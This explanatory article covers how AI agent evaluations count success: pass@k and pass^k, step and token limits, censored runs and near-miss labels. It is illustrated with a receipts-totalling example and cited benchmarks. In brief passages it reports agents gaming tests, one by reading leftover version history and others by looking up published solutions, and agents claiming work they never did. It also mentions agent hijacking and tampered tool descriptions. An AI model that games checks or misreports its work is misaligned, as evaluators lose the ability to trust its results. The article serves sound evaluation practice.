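# How AI agent evaluations report success: repeated runs, step limits, partial success and baselines run once

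## What is counted when an agent is said to succeed?

To evaluate an AI agent, someone gives it a job to do on a computer, lets it work without help and checks the result. The job may be to fix a bug in a program, change a customer's flight booking or find a weakness planted in a practice server. The same agent can succeed at a job on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators usually let it try several times and publish a count such as "3 of 10". Developers use these counts to choose between models, and researchers use them to argue that a new method works.

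### The basic terms

An agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act in an environment over many steps. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents government AI bodies from ten jurisdictions, gives a similar definition in *Best Practice* (2026): an agent uses tools, runs in a loop and works out for itself how to reach a goal. The software around the model is called the scaffold. It comprises the prompts (the standing instructions), the tools, any memory, and the loop that calls the model again after each action. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, also calls the scaffold a harness and points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and the harness together. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as a model-scaffold pair. By that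 definition, the same model in two scaffolds makes two agents, which can get different scores.

Suppose an office keeps forty scanned receipts from a business trip in a folder and wants the total in a file called total.txt. Two of the receipts are duplicates, and the correct total is 1,284.50 euros. This is a task, which consists of a starting situation, an instruction and a rule for judging the result. The agent can open a file, do a calculation or write to a file, and each action is one step. A run, often called a trial, attempt or rollout, is one complete attempt from a fresh copy of the folder. The evaluators stop any run that reaches 60 steps. This step limit is also called an iteration cap, maximum rounds or maximum turns. It is one kind of budget; others cap time, money or tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes).

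Suppose the evaluators want to know whether a notepad helps the agent. The model, the scaffold with the notepad and the 60-step limit together make one condition. The same model and limit without the notepad make another. The baseline is whatever the evaluators compare a condition against. Here it is the agent without the notepad, but it could also be an older model or a human bookkeeper. A once-only baseline is one that is run only once on each task.

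The evaluators run the agent with the notepad ten times. Three runs end with 1,284.50 in the file, and they report "3 of 10".

### Four choices behind "3 of 10"

An agent's reported success rate depends on what the evaluators count as success, when they stop a run, which runs they include and how they combine the runs into one number.

Success usually means that the environment ends up in the right state. Anthropic separates the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, and the receipts agent may announce the right total but never write the file. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. They compared the final database with the only correct one and checked that the agent's messages contained the information the customer needed.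 They concede that a run can pass both checks and still break the rules, for example by processing a return without the customer's explicit consent.

A rule can also be too strict. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing the results of scientific papers. A researcher then found that the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Because the fixes and the new scaffold were introduced together, the two scores don't show how much each contributed.

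According to *When Success Rates Mislead*, by the AI security company Irregular, a run typically continues until the agent succeeds or reaches a set limit. A receipts run that reaches its limit at step 60, after working through 38 receipts without a mistake, counts as a failure, just like a run that wrote a wrong total at step 12 and stopped. A count of seven failures may include both kinds of run.

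Evaluators also have to decide which runs to count. Suppose they launched twelve runs and lost two to a network fault. If they drop those two, the result is 3 of 10, or 30%; if they count them as failures, it is 3 of 12, or 25%. Successes can be doubtful too. On some internal tests, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs, which is why every run needs a clean start. NIST, the US standards institute, searched the records of its own past evaluations and found models that had passed cybersecurity tests by looking up published solutions online. If one of the three successful receipts runs had copied the total from a leftover file, the evaluators could score it as a failure (2 of 10) or discard it (2 of 9). Either choice is defensible if the report states which one they made.

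Finally, evaluators choose how to combine the results of several runs. They can take the average, the majority result or the best one, and the International Network warns that this choice affects what the evaluation measures. The effect is easy to underestimate because the runs themselves don't change.

### Three success rates from the same ten runs

Three measures are in common use:

- pass@1 is the probability that one run succeeds, averaged over tasks.
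- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, averaged over tasks. "Best of three" is the case k = 3.
- pass^k, spoken "pass hat k", is the probability that all k runs succeed, averaged over tasks.

For k = 1 they coincide. As k grows, pass@k can only rise or stay level, and pass^k can only fall or stay level.

The idea behind pass@k comes from work on program writing, where a computer can test each attempt. Kulal and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, translated line-by-line descriptions into programs. They succeeded 24.6% of the time with the top-ranked translation and 44.7% when their best method could try up to 100 candidates. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, supplied the estimator that evaluators now use. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Three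 years later, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for tasks an agent must complete every time.

Both estimators start from the same data. For each task, the evaluators make m runs, where m is at least k, and count c successes. Then, for that task:

pass@k = 1 − C(m−c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of m, ignoring order, and it is zero when m is less than k. The evaluators compute the value for each task and then take the mean over all tasks.

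For the receipts task, m is 10 and c is 3, so pass@1 is 3/10, or 30%. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three of the ten runs. In C(7, 3) = 35 of them, all three runs are failures. The other 85 contain at least one success, so pass@3 is 85/120, or about 71%. Only one contains all three successful runs, so pass^3 is 1/120, or about 0.8%. The agent's "success rate" on the same ten runs is therefore 30%, 71% or 0.8%, depending on the metric.

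Counting groups avoids a bias in the shorter method, which calculates the chance of success directly from the observed rate. If the true chance of success were exactly 30%, the chance of at least one success in three runs would be 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%. But 30% is only the observed rate, and Chen and colleagues show that putting it into this formula gives an answer that is too low on average. The formula in effect draws runs with replacement, so the same failed run can appear two or three times in one group, whereas three real attempts are always separate runs. The group count is unbiased because any k different runs are k independent attempts. If p is the true chance of success, all k fail with probability (1−p)^k, and averaging over all the groups leaves that expectation unchanged. The shorter method's bias also shrinks as m grows, so an agent can appear to improve just because it was run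 more often. For pass^k, the shorter method gives an answer that is too high on average. Here it gives 0.3³, or 2.7%, more than three times the 0.8% from the group count.

If an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, any eight of those runs must include at least one success. Counting groups therefore gives a pass@8 estimate of 100%, even though the next eight runs could all fail.

### Who needs which figure

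Pass@k is the right measure for a person who can retry easily and can tell when an attempt has worked. Irregular gives the example of an attacker on a computer system, who often needs to succeed only once and can try many times. Even an agent with a 1% success rate has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts, as long as every attempt has the same chance and the failures do not alert the defenders. NIST similarly concluded from its experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker tries to take control of somebody else's agent, that repeated attempts may give a more realistic picture of the risk. A researcher looking for one working program or one valid proof can also try many times and needs only one success.

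Pass@k is much more useful when someone can recognise a correct answer. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result of letting an oracle, which knows the tests in advance, pick the best of k samples. A version of Codex with further training produced at least one correct program among 100 samples for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers submitted only the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability, they solved 44.5%. In the office with the receipts, if three runs produce three different totals and nobody knows the right one, a pass@3 of 71% is little use until somebody adds up the receipts by hand.

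Someone who depends on a service needs pass^k, the chance that an agent handles a whole series of k requests without a fault. Yao and colleagues had customer service in mind, where people with the same request should get the same correct treatment. Anthropic calculates that an agent that handles a given request properly 75% of the time will handle three such requests in a row properly only about 42% of the time. Pass@1 is still useful here because it measures the share of customers who get what they came for, which is 75%. Pass^k matters most when one failure has serious consequences or when nobody checks the agent's work.

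The two measures can also move in opposite directions. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested a safeguard that checks some of an agent's actions before the agent carries them out. On a benchmark of tool use, with three runs per task, pass^3 rose for all nine models, while pass@3 fell for five of them. For those five, the safeguard made success more repeatable and slightly reduced the number of tasks they solved at least once. Whether that is an improvement depends on the user. (Setting one system's pass@k beside another's pass@1 is a different matter, and misleading.)

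### Ten runs of one task, or one run of ten tasks

"3 of 10" is also ambiguous about what the ten refers to. In the office example, it was ten runs of a single task. Another evaluator might run the agent once on each of ten different tasks and also report 3 of 10. People loosely call the ten a sample size in both cases, but the two tests support different conclusions.

Ten runs of the receipts task give an estimate of the agent's chance on that task, and no information about how it would do with invoices or timesheets. One run of each of ten tasks covers more ground, but it leaves open why the agent failed where it did. It may solve the same three tasks every time and never the other seven, or it may have a 30% chance at each of the ten. Both agents have a pass@1 of 30%, and they differ in everything else:

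| | Always solves the same 3 of 10 tasks | Has a 30% chance at each task |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 30% | 30% |
| pass@3 | 30% | 66% |
| pass^3 | 30% | 3% |

With one run per task, m is 1, and the estimators work only for k = 1. No calculation on such data can tell the two agents apart. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the difference matters in practice, because an operator can work around failures that always fall on the same tasks, for example by giving those tasks to a person, but not failures that fall on different tasks from run to run. Even so, Bjarnason and colleagues report that most papers run each task once and call the result pass@1.

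Real agents fall between the two columns. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in τ-bench on a single run, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The agent must therefore have been almost certain to succeed on some tasks and much less likely to succeed on others. Because success rates vary by task, evaluators have to compute pass^k for each task and then average the results; they cannot derive it from the overall success rate.

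NIST's *New Report*, which summarises a 2026 publication on the statistics of AI evaluation, draws a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is how well a system does on the particular questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. More runs of each task make both estimates more precise, but some uncertainty about generalized accuracy remains however many runs there are, because the test's designers might have picked other tasks. NIST illustrates variation between runs and between questions with two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question, but their accuracy varied more between questions than it did on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the logic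 questions, the models were less consistent on the same question.

The total number of runs can look more informative than it is. *Think Before You Act* used fifty airline tasks with three runs each, or 150 runs for each agent in each condition. But pass^3 counts each task only once, as solved all three times or not, so a change in one task's result moves the score by two percentage points.

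## What does the step limit do to the success rate?

In the receipts example, the evaluators stopped every run at 60 steps, so the 30% they reported is an estimate of the agent's chance of writing the correct total within 60 steps. The same agent might have scored 10% with a limit of 30 steps and 50% with a limit of 120.

Let S be the step at which a run succeeds, and let S be infinite for a run that would never succeed. The success rate under a limit of T steps is then

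F(T) = P(S ≤ T)

A published success rate is one point on the curve F, which gives the success rate at each step limit T. As T grows, the curve never falls, and it levels off at the share of runs that would succeed with no limit. This holds as long as the agent works the same way whatever its limit and stops once it has succeeded. An agent that keeps going might write the right total at step 50 and replace it with a wrong one at step 70, so it would pass under a limit of 60 and fail under a limit of 80.

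### The limit can decide which agent wins

Suppose the office tries two agents on a hundred tasks like the receipts task. Agent A adds up the amounts as it opens the files. If this works, it finishes quickly, and if it doesn't, more steps rarely help. Agent B lists all the files, checks for duplicates and only then starts adding. It is slow, but it gets more totals right in the end. Their success rates could look like this:

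| Step limit | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 34% | 44% | 46% | 47% | 47% |
| Agent B | 5% | 28% | 52% | 63% | 66% |

A is ahead by 16 points with a limit of 40 steps, but B is ahead by 6 points with a limit of 60. If evaluators publish results for only one of these limits, readers can't tell that the order would change at the other.

The step limit can change the ranking of real agents too. *SceneActBench* (2026), which tests agents that act in three-dimensional scenes, scored saved stages of each run as if the limit had been anywhere from 10 to 150 steps. Overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points from the lowest limit to the highest, depending on the configuration, and the ranking changed. Scores on the camera tasks rose by 51.3 points on average, while scores on the tasks with articulated objects hardly changed.

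### Experiments that varied the limit

Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDBENCH*, measured the curve directly. Their benchmark has 1,600 office tasks in seven languages, such as updating a pharmacy's stock ledger. An agent succeeds only if it does the task correctly and leaves all other files unchanged. The usual limit is 30 steps. To find out whether low scores came from too tight a limit, the researchers reran the benchmark with five different limits for six models. These are the success rates in percent:

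| Step limit | Gemini-3.1-Pro | GPT-4o | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | EuroLLM-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.4 | 27.3 | 21.6 | 13.2 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 47.1 | 36.2 | 31.5 | 21.0 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 30 | 49.2 | 38.6 | 34.6 | 24.1 | 12.5 | 10.8 |
| 40 | 49.6 | 39.4 | 35.8 | 25.6 | 13.4 | 11.6 |
| 50 | 49.5 | 39.5 | 36.0 | 26.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 |

The models gained 5.6 to 13.0 points when the limit rose from 10 to 30 steps, but only 0.3 to 1.9 points when it rose from 30 to 50. The six models rank in the same order at every limit, so a limit of 30 seems reasonable for this benchmark, where the reference solutions take 3.3 substantive actions on average. The limit does change the ratios between their scores. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored about seven times as high as EuroLLM-9B with 10 steps, and about four times as high with 50.

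A run that hits the step limit would not necessarily have succeeded with more steps. At 30 steps, 58% of EuroLLM-9B's runs hit the limit, yet allowing 20 more steps raised the success rate by only 1.1 points. According to Ranaldi and colleagues, agents spent the extra steps rereading files and making edits that brought them no closer to succeeding.

*SCOPE* (2025), which presents a method for improving an agent's prompts while the agent works, tested whether the baseline scored lower only because it ran out of steps. With 50% more steps, the baseline's score on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, rose from 32.73% to 33.13%, and the number of times it hit the limit fell only from 255 to 250. With the new method, the agent scored 56.97% and hit the limit 139 times. A shortage of steps therefore explains very little of the difference. Anyone who compares a new scaffold with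 an old one under a tight limit could run the same check.

*EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a plateau in a different kind of work. In each of its 102 short research projects, an agent has to find scientific papers, read their figures and tables, and answer a chain of questions. It succeeds only if every answer is right. Raising the limit from 5 to 10 tool calls increased the success rate and sharply reduced failures caused by the limit. Raising it from 10 to 15 had little effect on either, so most of the remaining failures had other causes. An agent that runs out of steps gets one last chance to answer from what it has found, so a run can reach the limit and still succeed.

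Some evaluators use such a curve to choose their limit. For *ESI-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning in which agents explore their surroundings, researchers tried limits from 5 to 50 steps, in increments of 5, with one model. Accuracy was nearly flat after 30 steps, so they used 30 for the main experiments. This is sensible for the model they tried, but a slower agent might still be improving at step 30.

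A step limit can lower one model's success rate much more than another's. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, Claude Opus 5 reached a limit of 20 steps in 0.5% of rounds and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 89.2%. Doubling the limit to 40 added 1.8 percentage points to Claude Opus 5's success rate. Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate rose from 3.0% to 13.0%, with 44.1% of its rounds still ending at the limit.

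### Can a longer limit make an agent worse?

Several studies report a lower score at the longest limit they tried than at a shorter one. In ESI-Bench, accuracy fell slightly beyond 40 steps, which the researchers attributed to redundant or distracting observations. In *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026), agents that place objects in a simulated home succeeded 51.5% of the time with 30 steps, more often with 50, and slightly less often with 100 than with 50. The paper's explanation is that errors accumulate over longer runs.

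In *MCP-SafetyBench*, Zong, Shen and colleagues (2025) test agents under attack, for example when somebody has tampered with the descriptions of the agent's tools. With GPT-4.1 on financial tasks, they measured a task success rate of 24.53% at a limit of 10 iterations, 30.19% at both 15 and 20, and 24.53% at 30. They attribute the drop at 30 to redundant or excessive reasoning.

The success rate on the 53 financial tasks fell from 30.19% (16 tasks) to 24.53% (13 tasks), a difference of three tasks. The evidence for the researchers' reading is strongest if exactly three tasks changed, all from success to failure. Even then, chance could easily explain the fall, because three tossed coins all land the same way up one time in four. If more tasks changed, some in each direction, the evidence is weaker.

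In the same paper's main results, GPT-4.1 scored 22.64% on the financial tasks (12 of 53) with a limit of 20 iterations. This differs by four tasks from the paper's other result for the same model, tasks and limit. The fall that Zong and colleagues set out to explain is three tasks, too few to support the conclusion that a long limit does harm. Gemini-3.1-Pro's score in WorldBench also fell between 40 and 50 steps, by 0.1 points, or about two tasks in 1,600, which is too small a drop to need an explanation.

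The proposed mechanism also needs evidence. If an agent is not told its step limit, its first 20 steps do not depend on whether the limit is 20 or 30. A run that finishes successfully by step 20 counts as a success under either limit. The longer limit can turn a success into a failure only if the run is still going at step 20, is in a state the grader would accept, and then spoils that state. This does happen, for instance when an agent keeps working after completing the task. Evaluators can check for it by scoring each long run at the step where the shorter limit would have ended it. If runs that failed at step 100 would have passed at step 50, the extra steps did harm. Otherwise, the lower score comes from chance or from an agent that was told its limit and worked differently as a result.

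### Why old logs cannot replace a rerun

Rerunning a benchmark at five limits costs a lot of money. A cheaper way is to take runs made under one long limit and count how many had succeeded by step 5, step 10 and so on. Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026), in *EmailBench*, did this for eight configurations on 206 email and office tasks, with one run per task and a limit of 15 iterations. Two of their curves cross. By iteration 5, the configuration labelled GPT-5 had completed 19.4% of the tasks and the one labelled o3 had completed 14.6%. By iteration 15, o3 was ahead with 22.3% to 20.9%. (That final lead is 46 tasks to 43, so it could easily be chance.)

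Singh and colleagues warn that these counts neither estimate nor bound the success rate under a lower limit. An agent may know its limit, for example because the prompt mentions it. With only five steps, it might skip its checks and answer sooner, which would turn some late successes into early ones. It might also rush and fail at tasks it would otherwise have solved in four steps. In other runs, an agent might finish the required work by step 5 and spend the next three steps checking it. The log would show a success at step 8, but the same run might have passed if the evaluators had stopped and graded it at step 5.

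An experiment in *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026) shows that raising the step limit can change an agent's behaviour a lot while barely changing its success rate. The agents answer questions by searching a memory. The researchers separate the step limit during the run from the search budget, which is the number of searches an answer may use and still count. They took all the runs in which an agent had made exactly two searches under a low step limit, and reran those questions with a limit of six steps. For the model Qwen3-8B, the share of correct final answers in the full set of 10,000 runs rose by only 1.71 percentage points. But wrong answers within the search budget fell from 38.48% to 9.55%, and runs that went over the budget rose from none to 37.65%. With more steps available, the agent often kept searching where it had previously settled for a wrong answer, which nobody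 could have worked out from the original logs. The researchers did not tell the agents how many searches they had left, because a different prompt for each budget would have changed their behaviour again.

### How to count a stopped run

In another example, an agent makes ten new runs of the receipts task, again with a limit of 60 steps. It succeeds in four, at steps 15, 25, 35 and 45, and gives up in three, at steps 12, 22 and 40. In the other three, it is still working at step 60, when the evaluators stop it.

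Most evaluators count the stopped runs as failures and report 4 of 10, or 40%. This is the right answer if the question is how often the agent succeeds within 60 steps.

Other evaluators might leave out the stopped runs because nobody knows how they would have ended. That gives 4 of 7, or 57%, the success rate among runs that ended by themselves. Few readers want to know that, and an agent can raise the figure by behaving worse. If the three runs that gave up had instead looped until step 60, the evaluators would have left them out too and reported 4 of 4, or 100%, for an agent that was no better.

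An evaluator can also treat the three stopped runs as unfinished. Statisticians call such runs censored, because they had not succeeded by step 60 and nobody knows whether or when they would have. The ten runs then give only a range for how often the agent would succeed without a step limit, from 40% if none of the three would have succeeded to 70% if all of them would have.

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, has methods for censored data. The best known is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. At each step where a run succeeds, it takes the share of the runs still under observation that did not succeed at that step, and it multiplies these shares together. The product is the estimated chance of not having succeeded so far. For the ten receipts runs it is

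9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 = 6/10

The estimated success rate within 60 steps is therefore 40%, the same as simple counting gives. The two results always match when all runs share one step limit, so the method doesn't change the success rate in such cases. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) is one example, since every run ends by step 20. The researchers record the step at which an agent first makes a claim, which ends the run, and treat runs without a claim as censored. This lets them study when agents stop and which conditions make them stop earlier.

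The method becomes useful when runs end at different points for reasons outside the agent. Suppose network faults had cut off two of the three unfinished runs at steps 20 and 30, and only the third had reached step 60. The calculation is now

9/10 × 7/8 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 0.525

This gives a success rate of 47.5%. Counting the two interrupted runs as failures would give 40%, and dropping them would give 50%. The estimator counts each interrupted run up to the point where it stopped. It assumes that the interruption had nothing to do with how the run was going, which is plausible for a network fault but much less so for a spending cap, since the most expensive runs are often the ones going badly.

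The runs that gave up need different treatment, because they had no further chance of success. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for real robots that pick up and place items, treats a timeout as censored because "the policy was working when we stopped watching it". It records an infinite time to success when the robot drops an item outside its workspace, and it never excludes a run for having no successes. In the receipts example with the common limit, treating the three runs that gave up as censored at steps 12, 22 and 40 would raise the estimate from 40% to 52%, because the calculation would assume that those runs could still have succeeded.

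### Average steps can mislead

Evaluators often publish the average number of steps next to the success rate, as a measure of efficiency. The ten receipts runs with the common limit average 37.4 steps, and the three stopped runs account for nearly half of all the steps taken. If the limit had been 120 and those three runs had used all 120 steps without succeeding, the average would have been 55.4. The agent would have looked much less efficient, even though the other seven runs were unchanged.

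A low average step count can be just as misleading. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit of 20 steps and averages the steps taken over all tasks, including failures. On web browsing, Qwen3-235B averaged 5.9 steps with a 10.7% success rate, GPT-5-mini averaged 14.5 steps with 36.2%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 19.9 steps with 4.0%. Qwen's low average comes mainly from short failures. DeepSeek's average is close to the limit.

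Averaging steps over successes alone, as Ranaldi and colleagues do, makes an agent that solves only easy tasks look quick. A longer limit can also raise this average by adding late successes. Separate averages for successes and failures are more informative. In EmailBench, GPT-5 averaged 3.21 iterations on passes and 2.12 on failures, partly because it made no tool call in 71 of its 163 failed runs.

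The restricted mean is a better single figure. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* uses it for the time until a claim. When it is used for the time until success, every unsuccessful run counts as the full 60 steps, whether the agent gave up or the evaluators stopped it. The ten receipts runs then average 48 steps, and an agent cannot improve its figure by giving up early. The restricted mean still depends on the step limit, so it can only be compared between agents that had the same limit.

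### AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens

One step may be a short command or many pages of reasoning. On a set of lateral thinking puzzles in UniACE, Gemini-3-Flash took slightly fewer steps than GPT-5-mini (17.4 against 19.5) but used 34 times as many input tokens. A step limit would affect the two models about equally, but a token limit could stop Gemini far sooner. Some evaluators therefore limit tokens instead, and the success rates they report still depend on the limit they choose.

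The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures time horizons in cybersecurity. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model can complete with a given probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% probability under this limit.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two reasons for keeping the limit. First, it makes results comparable across models and over time. If newer models also had larger budgets, nobody could tell how much of their improvement came from the extra tokens. Second, without the limit, the institute could no longer calculate a horizon, the task length at which success drops to 80%. That calculation requires tasks that the model sometimes fails, and the longest task in this set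 takes an expert 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt with the limit, and all six on every attempt without it. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt even with the limit, which leaves the upper end of its horizon very uncertain.

AISI says that its limit and simple scaffold together understate what models can do. It found that about 8% of the same narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

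The limit probably understates some models' abilities more than others'. AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits in its larger simulated networks, where it allows up to 100 million tokens. A fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens may therefore hide more of what newer models can do and make the trend look slower than it would with a higher limit. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, and it stated that the estimate applies under the token limit. The figure is suited to comparing models on equal terms, but judging what a well-funded attacker could achieve requires the success rate at a much higher limit.

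## How are near-misses and other incomplete runs classified?

In the first receipts example, "3 of 10" left seven failed runs, which could have gone wrong in quite different ways. Evaluators often sort such runs into categories, because a developer who wants to improve an agent needs to know more than how often it failed. Some categories describe how close a run came to the goal, others how it ended or why it failed. Every failed run can have one of each:

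| How close it came | How it ended | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Right total, saved under the wrong file name | The agent declared the task finished | It misread the instruction |
| 38 of 40 receipts added correctly | Step limit | It used a slow method |
| 5 of 40 receipts added correctly | Step limit | It kept reopening the same file |
| Nothing added | Crash | The scaffold had a fault |

Published lists of failure types often mix the causes of failure with the ways a run ends. Zhu and colleagues sort failures into six types: output that the software cannot parse, wrong use of a tool, faulty reasoning, reaching the step limit, overflowing the context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and running out of time. The last three are limits that end a run, and a run can reach them because of any of the first three problems or none of them.

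The label "reached the step limit" can be correct but leave out why a run failed. In one case, an agent with 20 steps had to name the richest person, according to Forbes in April 2025, from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. It worked out that the country was China, but the Forbes pages repeatedly blocked its requests. At step 20 it gave the only name it had found on a page it could open, which was wrong. With saved copies of the relevant pages, the agent followed a similar plan and answered correctly in five steps.

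An agent can both reason badly and reach the step limit in one run, so Zhu and colleagues let a language model assign several labels to a run. They then report each label's share of all labels, which is easy to misread. If the agent reasoned badly and reached the limit in all ten failed runs, each label would make up 50% of the 20 labels, although both applied to every run. For GPT-5-mini, the step limit accounts for 32.4% of the labels, so the share of its failed runs with this label is at least that high and could be much higher. Using a single label per run avoids this problem but makes the rater choose between the ending and the cause. It is clearer to record one ending for each run and, separately, as many causes as apply.

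### The "almost there" mark

*Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026) has an explicit rule for near-misses. The agents start with an ordinary user account on a practice computer and try to gain administrator rights. There are twelve cases, with three runs each and at most 40 rounds per run. A run is "almost there" if the agent found the right path and issued a nearly correct command that failed only because of a minor, recoverable error, such as a missing prefix or a badly formed argument. The researchers never count these runs as successes.

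When GPT-4o received a hint for each case, it solved 8 of the 12 and nearly solved another two. Its score is 67%, but counting the near-misses as successes would have raised it to 83%.

The rule is fairly strict, since looking in the right place is not enough, but "minor" still leaves a lot to judgment. It could mean that the correction is short or that it takes little knowledge to make. An agent may never make even a one-word correction if it doesn't know the word belongs there. "Recoverable" is also hard to judge, because the agent did not recover. If it issued the faulty command in round 39, a few more rounds might have been enough. But an agent that issued it in round 5, read the error message and tried something else was not close in practice. Probst and colleagues found that small models often repeat commands and ignore useful output. A rater could make the rule firmer by entering the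 corrected command to see whether it works, and by noting how many rounds the agent had left.

Their main results also give only one symbol for the three runs of each case. If every run can succeed, come close or fail outright, three runs can turn out in ten ways, ignoring their order. Assuming that the near-miss symbol means no run succeeded and at least one came close, the ten combinations reduce to three symbols:

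| Symbol | Combinations it can stand for |
|---|---|
| Solved | Six, from three successes to one success and two outright failures |
| Almost there | Three: one, two or three near-misses |
| Unsolved | One: three outright failures |

The researchers add a chart of how many runs solved each case, so readers can tell a reliable success from a single lucky one. Readers still can't see the near-misses in a case that another run solved, or tell whether an unsolved case had one near-miss or three.

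Near-misses can also recur without turning into successes. When the researchers tried combinations of five techniques on one small model, the same case got the near-miss symbol under seven combinations. The agent solved it under only one combination, in one run out of three. An error that looks minor to a rater may be hard for the agent to overcome.

### Four outcomes and a checklist

In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) at the University of Virginia classified separately how each run ended, how far it got and what caused the result. They tested two versions of PentestGPT, a scaffold for penetration testing (attacking a computer system with permission to find its weaknesses). In the older version, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 proposes commands and a person carries them out without correcting them. The newer version uses Claude Opus 4.8 and works without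 a person.

Each run gets one of four outcomes:

- A success is a run in which the agent reaches the objective and there is direct evidence of it.
- A stall is a run that ends without success after a sustained period of no progress.
- A generation failure is a run in which the system produces no task it can act on and does not recover after one retry.
- An aborted run is one that cannot continue because of an outside problem, such as a lost network connection.

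"No progress" means the agent finds nothing new and tries nothing meaningfully different. Changing only a username or a file path does not count as different. The researchers decide this by reading the end of the record, not by counting steps, and they keep that part so others can check the decision.

Two of the three practice machines each have a 14-item checklist for measuring how far a run got. Each list is based on at least two independent published solutions and was finished before the run records were read. An item counts only if the record contains command output or other direct evidence, so the agent's own claim is not enough. Other valid routes also earn credit. The third machine, Metasploitable 2, has no checklist because it has several separate weaknesses and no single intended route.

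These are the results without an extra memory feature that the researchers tested separately:

| Machine | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | Solved 5 of 5 | Solved 3 of 3 |
| Bob | Solved 0 of 1, with 7 of 14 items | Solved 3 of 3 |
| Tr0ll | Solved 0 of 2, with 9 and 7 of 14 items | Solved 3 of 3 |

The older system failed its only run on the Bob machine but completed half the checklist items. A score of "0 of 1" would not distinguish that run from one that achieved nothing. The newer system gets 14 of 14 items on both machines, but this only restates that it solved them, because a solved run gets all 14 by definition. With only one to five runs per condition, the researchers draw no statistical conclusions. They also don't claim to know why the newer system did better, since the two systems differ in model, scaffold, autonomy and memory.

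The researchers recorded the causes of failure separately and counted how often each occurred. In the run on Bob, the agent gained a first foothold and then spent about six rounds on variations of one idea. The researchers noted this fixation at least three times, a failure to connect findings once and a misread output once. In one run on Tr0ll, the agent behaved at least three times as if it had forgotten an earlier result, which suggests a memory problem. But it later recovered a useful clue, misread it and spent the rest of the run on the mistake. Because the most frequent error was not the one that ended the run, such counts need care when used to answer the study's main question, whether better memory would help such agents.

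Lovelace and colleagues concede that some of these decisions, such as whether two actions belong to the same broader approach, are less objective than others. They say independent scoring would strengthen future evaluations.

### Runs that evaluators leave out

Lovelace and colleagues include a run in their statistics only if the practice machine worked and the run ended because of the agent's own behaviour. They exclude runs with a misconfigured machine, a crash or a refusal by the model's provider, as well as runs that reached their turn or decision limit while the agent was still making progress.

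This makes sense because the researchers want to know where the agent's reasoning breaks down, and a run that ended too early can't show that. Their rule is also better than dropping every stopped run, because a run in which the agent repeats the same steps until the limit still counts as a failure.

But the rule raises the success rate, as dropping stopped runs did in the receipts example. If four of ten runs succeed, four stall and two reach the limit while still making progress, excluding the last two raises the rate from 40% to 50%. This amounts to assuming that those two would have succeeded as often as the other eight. That may be too generous, since an agent still working at the limit has often had more trouble than one that finished early, or too harsh, if both agents were about to succeed. The rate also depends on a rater's judgment, made after seeing that the run did not succeed.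 If the rater decides that one of the two had stalled, the rate becomes 4 of 9, or 44%.

Excluding runs that reach the step limit can distort comparisons between agents more than it distorts a single agent's success rate. Suppose two agents each succeed in four of ten runs. The first gives up in the other six. The second is slower and is still making progress at the limit in five of its other six. If those five runs are excluded, the first agent scores 40% and the second scores 80% (4 of 5), although they solved the task equally often within the limit.

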